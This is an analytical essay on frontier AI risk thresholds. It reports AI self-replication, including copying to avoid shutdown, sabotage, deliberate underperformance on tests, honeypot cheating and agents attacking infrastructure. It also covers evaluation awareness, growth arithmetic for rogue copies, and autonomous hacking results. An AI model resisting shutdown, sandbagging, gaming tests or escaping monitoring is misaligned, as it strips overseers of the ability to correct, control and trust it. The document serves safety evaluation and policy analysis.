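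In most of these trials, people also supplied the reason to replicate. For the 2024 study's shutdown test, the researchers played a bad actor and added code that turned a shutdown signal into an instruction to replicate. The 2025 study reports some cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. Unlike the headline figure of 11 models, those cases are evidence about propensity.

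*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) starts from this distinction, arguing that a high success rate at replicating does not imply a high risk of replication. It tests more than 20 agents under realistic work pressures and finds that significant risks are common. However, it counts an agent as replicating when it starts additional instances of itself in response to its circumstances or its task. An agent can do that inside its operator's own cloud account, where the main danger is a large bill or an unstable system. Given how many meanings "replication" has, it is not surprising that Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication up to mid-2025 as only "Speculative".

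### Results from 2026

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, reported a test in which agents had to break into the second machine. The agent had to find a weakness in a computer on a test network, get in and start a working copy, which could then do the same to another computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in one year.

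Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so each installed a Qwen model instead of copying itself. The 81% therefore measures hacking and installation but not the first part of replication, and the resulting copies are Qwen agents with Qwen's abilities. The figures for self-replication in the ordinary sense come from the two Qwen models that Palisade tested on their own, which succeeded in between 6% and 33% of attempts.

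Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also points out that Palisade had made the target machines vulnerable on purpose. The outside experts it consulted worried less about a model getting out of control than about criminals using such agents to automate familiar attacks. If a criminal releases an open-weight model with instructions to spread, the model needs no propensity of its own to escape.

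Breaking into a machine can also remove the need for money, if the copy can run there. Import AI (2026) describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The worm runs an AI model on its victims' processors and uses the model to work out how to infect the next machine, so the victims pay for the computing.

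The newest result comes from experiments at Anthropic on much cheaper machines, household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). In these simplified tests, models at least as strong as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could replicate from start to finish. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Even so, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

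If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. An important qualification is that the tests were simplified. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that they left out some security steps.

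As of late 2026, models can reliably start copies in a laboratory and can obtain poorly defended machines. Open-weight models have no trouble getting their own weights, but these tests did not cover whether the best closed models could get theirs. The success rates are least informative about the fourth part, how long a copy lasts once people are looking for it, because they only measure whether a copy starts.

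### What a copy still needs

Suppose a model gets a copy running somewhere its developer does not know about. To cause a severe loss of control, the copy still has to cover its costs, survive a search and be able to do great harm.

The first two conditions largely determine how big a rogue population could become. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day, rents its server for $50 a day, and can set up another copy for $50. Its $10 daily profit pays for a new copy every five days. If its copies do equally well, the population doubles every five days and passes a thousand in about 50 days. A copy that earned $45 a day would eventually be unable to pay for its server.

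If people find and remove 40% of the copies in each five-day period, the population still grows, but only by a fifth per period, and it takes about 190 days to reach a thousand. If they remove more than half, it shrinks. Small changes in earnings or in the removal rate can therefore determine whether the population grows large or dies out. A test that stops when the copy answers a greeting doesn't measure earnings or the removal rate.

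Stolen computing power changes the first condition much more than the second. Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on household devices might be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. By the same arithmetic, defenders would have to clear more than half of the infected devices in each doubling time, and few people check what software their household devices are running. Growth would still have a limit. Copies that use stolen computing power would run out of machines they can break into, and copies that earn money would start to compete for the same work or the same victims. That limit depends at least as much on the world's defences as on the model.

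METR addressed survival with a more general measure, the time horizon, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for the model, with a wide margin of error. On an aggressive reading of the trend, it projected that OpenAI's models would reach about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what rogue replication requires.

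One task that METR placed beyond 20 hours was setting up a model server that keeps working when hardware fails. A copy on its own would eventually need such a server, and it would also have to avoid fraud investigators and the police. METR expected this to take much more reliability than agents had, since agents that solved hour-long coding problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This was a reasonable inability argument, but it covered only six months and assumed no breakthroughs, and models have improved a great deal since then.

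The third condition, great harm, is in tension with the second. A copy is easiest to hide on cheap devices that nobody watches, but only small models fit on them. The most capable models need expensive processors, which are fewer and whose owners are more likely to notice that someone else is using them. Small models could still do damage if there were enough of them, and they keep getting better, so this protection isn't permanent. Even so, the model most likely to survive in the wild may not be the one most able to do harm. Some fictional scenarios of AI escape make the same assumption. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* has rogue replication starting in mid-2026 with systems too weak to matter much, more than a year before a far stronger one escapes.

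Whether replication is enough also depends on the definition of loss of control. A model that had mastered all four parts would meet the literal definition in the EU's Code of Practice even if its copies did nothing but persist. Under a definition that requires severe harm, the same copies would be a nuisance but not a loss of control until they could do something worse.

### Damage from the inside

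A model that a company already uses does not have to carry out any of the four parts of self-replication. The company holds the weights, pays for the computing power, starts as many copies as the work requires and keeps them running. The model is still subject to oversight.

For this reason, Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. METR uses "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. A model can quietly sabotage its assigned safety research without such a deployment, because it does the damage during its ordinary work. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a personal essay by an Anthropic researcher, treats this kind of sabotage as a major threat from systems at roughly human level.

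METR accepts that this path exists. It treats rogue replication and the automation of AI research as the two main precursors of an AI takeover, and thinks the risk is probably low if models can do neither. But it says agents might contribute to a takeover without either, by sabotaging AI developers or other institutions that rely heavily on them. Undetected sabotage could weaken later efforts to prevent a takeover.

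Some companies now assess this path separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage assessments are harder to scope than replication tests. METR covered general sabotage for an earlier model but left it out of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because deciding which kinds of sabotage to include had become increasingly difficult. Replication has a recognisable end point, which may be one reason people still test for it.

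Between sabotage and escape there is a middle case, in which agents run unnoticed on the company's own machines. They would have to start copies and keep them hidden, but would not need to smuggle out weights or earn money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied this risk with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. "Minimal" and "plausibly" are significant hedges, but only months earlier METR had judged that rogue replication in the outside world looked very unlikely, which suggests that the route inside the company is easier.

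These cases fit together under what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems either have, or could acquire for themselves, enough access, resources and capabilities to cause loss of control. Replication could help a system acquire these for itself, but a system can do without replicating if people have already given it the access.

### Replication as a warning sign

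People who want to keep replication as a warning sign can accept both arguments. They reply that in nearly every scenario somebody eventually notices the problem and tries to stop the model, and that copies elsewhere make this harder. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a warning from Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop because it could spread copies of itself across thousands of machines.

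On this view, replication affects how an incident ends more than whether it begins. A company that discovers sabotage by one of its own models can switch the model off and start repairing the damage. If the model has also placed a copy outside the company, switching off the company's servers no longer ends the incident. The harm from the sabotage may be the same in both cases, but the company can't be confident that the harm has stopped if a copy is running elsewhere.

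This seems right about full replication, including the ability to survive removal, but it is less convincing about the abilities that laboratories have tested so far. Ladish's forecast goes well beyond Palisade's experiment, in which the weaknesses were planted and the strongest models copied somebody else's weights. Security companies and police have also dismantled large networks of infected computers, but often by seizing the servers that controlled them. The replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would have no such servers.

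A warning sign also has to appear at a useful time. A threshold at the level of the Fudan tests would have triggered for models released in 2024, long before any of them could have sustained itself. Anthropic had a similar problem with its original replication threshold, which it turned into a checkpoint. A more informative test would focus on the fourth part. Testers could place copies on a closed network and measure how long they last while a competent team tries to remove them.

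For a closed model, the developer would also need to know whether the model could access its own weights, which depends as much on the company's security as on the model. The warning has to come before release if the model is open-weight, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

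## Evading oversight, and what it does to every other test

Tests for self-replication, hacking, AI research or help with biological weapons measure a model's ability only if the model tries. If a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its score can look like that of a model that lacks the ability. So a model that can evade oversight might do harm unnoticed and might also make the results of every other test misleading.

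### Why two abilities share one threshold

Google combines stealth and situational awareness in a single tracked level, which makes sense because stealth depends on awareness. Suppose a model works as a customer support agent and could close more tickets by ignoring some of its rules. It can reliably avoid getting caught only if it knows that somebody checks the tickets and has some idea how. It might get away with a few violations by luck, but serious sabotage usually takes many steps. A model with a 5% chance of discovery at each step gets through ten steps undetected about 60% of the time, and fifty steps about 8% of the time. It has to know how people are monitoring it to do much better.

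The two abilities don't have to be equally strong. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company argued in 2025 that a misaligned model would need only basic situational awareness, but stealth at the level of the best humans, to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Models will probably reach that level of awareness before they reach that level of stealth. After that, any argument that they are unable to cause such harm has to rest on their lack of stealth.

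### Google DeepMind's results

Phuong and colleagues built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In the awareness tests, a model has to work out facts about its set-up and use them. In one, the task needs a long answer but the model's settings allow only short ones, and the testers measure whether it notices the limit and deals with it. In the stealth tests, the model has to reach a goal that overseers would object to without raising suspicion. One of these uses a support agent like the one above, whose score depends on how well it understands the checks. Phuong and colleagues found no worrying level of either ability in the leading models of early 2025.

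Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests for which Google DeepMind gave a result. The company concluded that the model lacked the abilities its threshold required. That conclusion mattered because outside testers had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances, so the model's behaviour alone would not have supported a judgment that severe harm was very unlikely. The company's experts reviewed the finding and still made that judgment because they considered the model not good enough at stealth and awareness.

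On one stealth test, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. The drop could be due to chance, to prompts that suited the older models better, or to the new model deliberately underperforming. There is no particular reason to suspect deliberate underperformance, but it would produce the same low score.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three awareness tests that no other model had solved consistently, including the one with the length limit. The model's stealth was about the same as before and its performance on the other awareness tests was inconsistent, so it stayed below the alert threshold. Such a large improvement in one release makes that threshold less reliable as a warning between regular tests, at least for awareness.

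Google DeepMind now also considers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance outside its work on misalignment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on both within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a test catches 90% of the models that have a dangerous ability, provided they try. If half of those models recognise the test and hold back, so that they always pass as safe, the test catches 90% of the other half, which is only 45% of all models with the ability.

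The chance that a model with a clean result has the ability depends on how likely the ability was before the test. Suppose the prior probability is 20%, so 200 of 1,000 models have the ability. If all 200 try, the test misses 20 of them. Together with the 800 models that lack the ability, that makes 820 clean results, so a model with a clean result has a 20/820 chance of having the ability, or about 2.4%. If half of the capable models hold back, those 100 all get clean results, as do 10 of the 100 that try. The chance rises to 110/910, or about 12%.

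This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the prior probability and *c* is the share of capable models that the test catches, then

*P*(capable, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 0.2, lowering *c* from 0.9 to 0.45 raises the probability of danger after a clean result from 2.4% to 12%. The clean result is still useful evidence, since the probability was 20% before the test. But a developer who relied on the 90% figure would underestimate the danger by a factor of five.

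Of the 110 capable models that pass, 100 held back. These are the worst ones to miss, because they have both a dangerous ability and a tendency to hide it. Three such tests with independent errors would miss only one in a thousand of the capable models that try. But a model that holds back on one test may well hold back on all three. In that case, the same 100 models pass every time, so the extra tests barely help, and the probability that a model with three clean results is capable is still about 11%. A positive result remains as informative as before, because a model that demonstrates an ability has it.

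A model needs less stealth to spoil a test than to carry out sabotage. A saboteur has to get harmful work past people who may inspect it, while a model in a test may only have to give a few wrong answers. A model with strong awareness and mediocre stealth could stay below a threshold that combines the two and still distort other test results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores somewhat fit this pattern, but they are not evidence that it deliberately underperformed on any test.

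Developers have to show that their model is not holding back on tests. In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), the sabotage assessment that METR reviewed, Anthropic claimed that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks. When it considered whether deception could have distorted the evidence, it cited, among other points, the models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation. It also admitted it was not highly confident that it had brought out their full ability to deceive. This kind of argument weakens as models get better at recognising tests, even if nothing else about them changes.

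### How often models recognise tests

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's late-2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives figures based on the model's internal states as well as its words. An investigator with interpretability tools, which give a partial view of those states, reviewed transcripts from automated audits of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%, as recounted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

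Neo Research, a research lab, found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

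Rates of test awareness from different laboratories are hard to compare because the scenarios and definitions vary. A high rate can also come from a general tendency to suspect a test. A model that labels 60% of tests as tests, and 60% of real conversations as well, cannot tell them apart, so a measure of test awareness needs examples of both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) combines transcripts of current safety tests with transcripts from a range of real deployments. It also measures how easy individual benchmarks are to recognise, so a developer could find out which of its own tests are most obvious.

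### What models do when they recognise one

Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test, and those that do may behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. One would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when somebody is watching.

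Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often named the wrong purpose. Those models may simply have misjudged what the testers wanted, but a model that guessed the purpose correctly could use that knowledge to look safer than it is.

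One Anthropic model seems to do something closer to this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the OpenAI result, because the line revealed some of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. Measuring Fable 5.2 only with the line in place would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

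Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. One would expect this pattern from a model that recognises and avoids traps without having become much more honest. The evidence is thin, though, because peralice did the work in a couple of days and used a single ordinary task as the control. Peralice also calls the work very tentative.

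*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that *Gram*, an automated auditing tool, found misbehaviour by Google's models in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with an auditor set up for red-teaming. Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test, so the rate in real use could be higher than these figures. Sometimes it acted worse, perhaps because a model that thinks a scene is fictional has less reason to be careful.

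Nobody can correct a test score for awareness without knowing how much awareness changed the score and in which direction. This is cheema's complaint about the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic measured how often awareness shaped a choice, but gave little or no estimate of what the model would otherwise have chosen.

### Underperforming on purpose

The evidence so far is about behaviour. In tests of ability, the danger is that a model deliberately scores low, and most of the research on this involves models that were instructed to do badly or had a reason to. The rates of test awareness above can't be used in place of the "half" in the worked example, because a model can notice a test and still do its best.

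*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then told them to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and at following instructions were more prone to underperform. The researchers supplied the motive, so the result is evidence only of the models' ability to underperform. It suggests that the models whose scores matter most are also the most able to fake them.

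Models may also underperform when the context suggests that a high score will have bad consequences, as *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes. On coding tasks, however, the models stated in their reasoning that they meant to do badly and then wrote correct code anyway. If this holds for stronger models, tests of hacking and AI research, which involve a lot of working code, may be more trustworthy than multiple-choice tests of biology. But it may well not hold, because a model that fails to carry out its plan today may manage to after another year of training.

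Psychologists have a long-standing method for detecting people who fake memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to models. Somebody who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 on questions with four options, so somebody who gets 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. When the researchers told the small models in the study to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so this method did not expose them. A clever model would presumably imitate a mediocre one, which would also evade the method by keeping its score above chance.

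Comparing related abilities may work better. Abilities tend to rise together, so a model that does well on harmless biology but badly on closely related dangerous questions deserves a closer look. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, suggests this check. A model could only defeat it by underperforming consistently across a whole field, which users would probably notice.

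### Whether models are only matching patterns

Sceptics can reply that "awareness" is too strong a word for much of this. Many safety tests use scenes that would almost never occur in real use, and a model that remarks on this may only be recognising a familiar kind of story. In the case Chow describes, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a scene was probably fictional, but an ordinary reader may well have noticed the same thing.

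Some of Anthropic's own findings support the sceptics. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and different phrasing, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Clear cases came mostly from scenes that signalled a test and from the most extreme scenes, such as one in which a misaligned AI had supposedly stolen the model.

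The objection is a good argument against the idea that these models are plotting, but a weaker defense of the test results. If tests contain cues that real use lacks, and a model behaves differently in response to them, then its score is misleading whether or not it understands anything. If the objection is right, more realistic tests might fix this, because a model that reacts only to artificial scenarios should behave normally in realistic ones.

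That explanation also fits the latest models less well. The honeypot peralice used was equally artificial with and without the added line, so its artificiality cannot explain why Fable 5.2 cheated so much less with the line, though the model could still have been reacting to the wording. Other examples involve knowledge of training itself, which takes more than recognising a familiar scene. GLM-5.3 has reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions could affect its later behaviour through training, and Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how its training method reinforces behaviour (Cam, 2026, *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*).

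It would not be reassuring if models stopped mentioning tests, either. The commentary on *Claude Opus 4.6* argues that such remarks should peak when models are aware enough to notice a test but not yet aware enough to keep quiet about it. After the peak, a falling rate could mean that models notice fewer tests or that they notice them without saying so. Anthropic's measurements of internal states could help distinguish the two, if the tools read those states correctly.

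Cam proposes that developers remove details of specific tests and monitoring systems from the text they train models on. That would make it harder for models to recognise the tests and adjust their behaviour to suit them, although Cam acknowledges that the case for it relies heavily on intuition. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. It also monitors models during training and deployment, as its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes. These methods are more useful for measuring what a model tends to do than what it can do. Ordinary use seldom shows whether a model could break into a secure network or help to make a weapon, so developers still need tests in which the model tries to do these things.

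## Hacking and AI research: abilities that can supply the others

A model that can copy itself still has to obtain its weights, and a model that can hide its actions still needs access to something worth tampering with. Hacking and AI research could supply these missing pieces. A model that can break into computer systems might gain access that nobody gave it. A model that can do AI research might help build a successor that is better at everything, including hacking and hiding. If any single capability is enough for loss of control, it is probably one of these two.

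### OpenAI's thresholds for hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for hacking, and a model can reach each in two ways. It reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, either by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

The Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, which are systems whose owners have taken particular care to secure them. A model reaches the threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many critical real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal.

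OpenAI's High threshold covers an increase in a danger that already exists, since criminals and governments hack today. Its Critical threshold is for threats with no ready precedent, and only Critical calls for safeguards against those threats throughout a model's development. Safeguards during development matter for loss of control because a model could attack the company training it long before release. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets at the Critical level, along with military and industrial systems.

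When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also set up monitors to read Astra's chain of thought whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

On 1 September Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. It had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating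 system.

A model rated Critical may still fail to break into some systems. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, found that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, so these results are compatible with its rating, but they don't show whether Astra could break into a developer's best-guarded servers.

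### The UK institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. The model finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22.

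AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

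Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, so money is hardly an obstacle. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would matter to an intruder that gets only one chance.

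*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. The machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

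Other differences could make a real organisation's network either harder or easier to attack. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old software that organisations accumulate. A larger network takes longer to search, but careless users and forgotten machines offer more ways in. AISI also thought that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

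### What a break-in shows about loss of control

The disabled safeguards matter most for misuse, because they are mainly meant to stop people who ask for an attack. The missing defenders matter more for loss of control, because a developer that suspects its own model can read the model's reasoning, watch its network traffic and switch it off partway through an attack.

A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. An attack that took GPT-6 Astra's median time would have about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance would be about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and about 57% at the time of its best run. On these assumptions, a better hacker needs less stealth because it finishes sooner. Whether this holds in practice depends on how much detectable activity the faster attack produces, which the test was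 not set up to measure. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its ranges imposed no penalty for setting off alerts, and on Zero Energy nobody was there to respond to them.

The access a model starts with also matters. The models in AISI's test began on a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the target network. A model in a well-isolated test environment would first have to break out. A model that works as an engineer inside its own developer might start with more access than AISI gave, and would have legitimate reasons to be on the network.

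To escape, a model with administrative control of a network would still have to get its weights out and keep a copy running elsewhere. The same kind of access could help with both, which is why the result is relevant to loss of control.

Finally, AISI told the models to attack, so the results are evidence of capability, not propensity. OpenAI tested propensity after the Hugging Face breach, using honeypots to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra, the better hacker, never did. That result may understate Astra's propensity if it recognised the trap, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in a similar test.

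### How developers define automated AI research

Hacking mainly gives a model access, while AI research could give its successors new abilities. Anthropic has a threshold for AI research partly for this reason, warning in its policy that AI research alone could speed up progress until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Those threats include chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned systems.

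A model developer can meet Anthropic's threshold in two ways. The first is that its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of progress doubles. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend, if it continues, must also look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

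Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In a normal year in Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls effective scale. At double the pace, the company makes two years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times.

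The example also shows how much of the extra progress the research itself would have to provide. AI researchers can improve algorithms fairly directly, but they can't directly make chip factories produce more. If computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If *s* is the speed-up in algorithmic progress and computing power grows as before, then in this example

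overall speed-up = (1 + *s*) / 2

An AI system that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore raise the overall pace by only half, to a gain of 27 times a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might do less, because they would still share the same machines for their experiments. Anthropic warns that doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. The formula depends on computing power and algorithms contributing equally. If algorithms normally contribute more, the required speed-up is smaller.

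OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement requires a much larger change. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by causing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework's example of a generation is the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. On Anthropic's baseline, five times the normal pace would be a gain of 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000 times, in a year. If computing power grew as before, algorithmic progress would have to be nine times as fast as before to reach that gain.

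OpenAI's High threshold is lower and vaguer. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google's two critical levels, like Anthropic's two conditions, separate speeding up AI research from automating it, but Google doesn't specify how many times faster research must become to reach the speedup level.

The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires stronger security at High and a halt to further development at Critical. Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach than Critical, but reaching it does not automatically trigger a halt. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI systems to search those logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically assess its models' alignment. Its more demanding measures are again only recommendations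 to the industry.

A threshold based on pace partly measures the company as well as the model. The same model could double the pace of progress at a laboratory with plenty of spare processors but barely change it at one that is short of them. A change in pace also shows up late, because the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can measure the model. OpenAI therefore calls its pace condition a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one.

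### The evidence in late 2026

The closest outside look at automated research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the details.

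The figure of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. With this range, the yearly gain in Anthropic's example could be anywhere from 11 times to nearly 600 times. AI also improves most easily on well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

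Anthropic's own judgement changed quickly. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means a gain of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two, and that difference is too small for such an uncertain measurement to detect.

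Zinner also tracks the wording of Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the progress it expected from later models, not on what it had seen in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

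The two statements are consistent because Anthropic's policy allows it to act on an expected doubling. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to wait for a lagging indicator, but its decision depends on forecasts that it has not published in full. Outsiders can't tell which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

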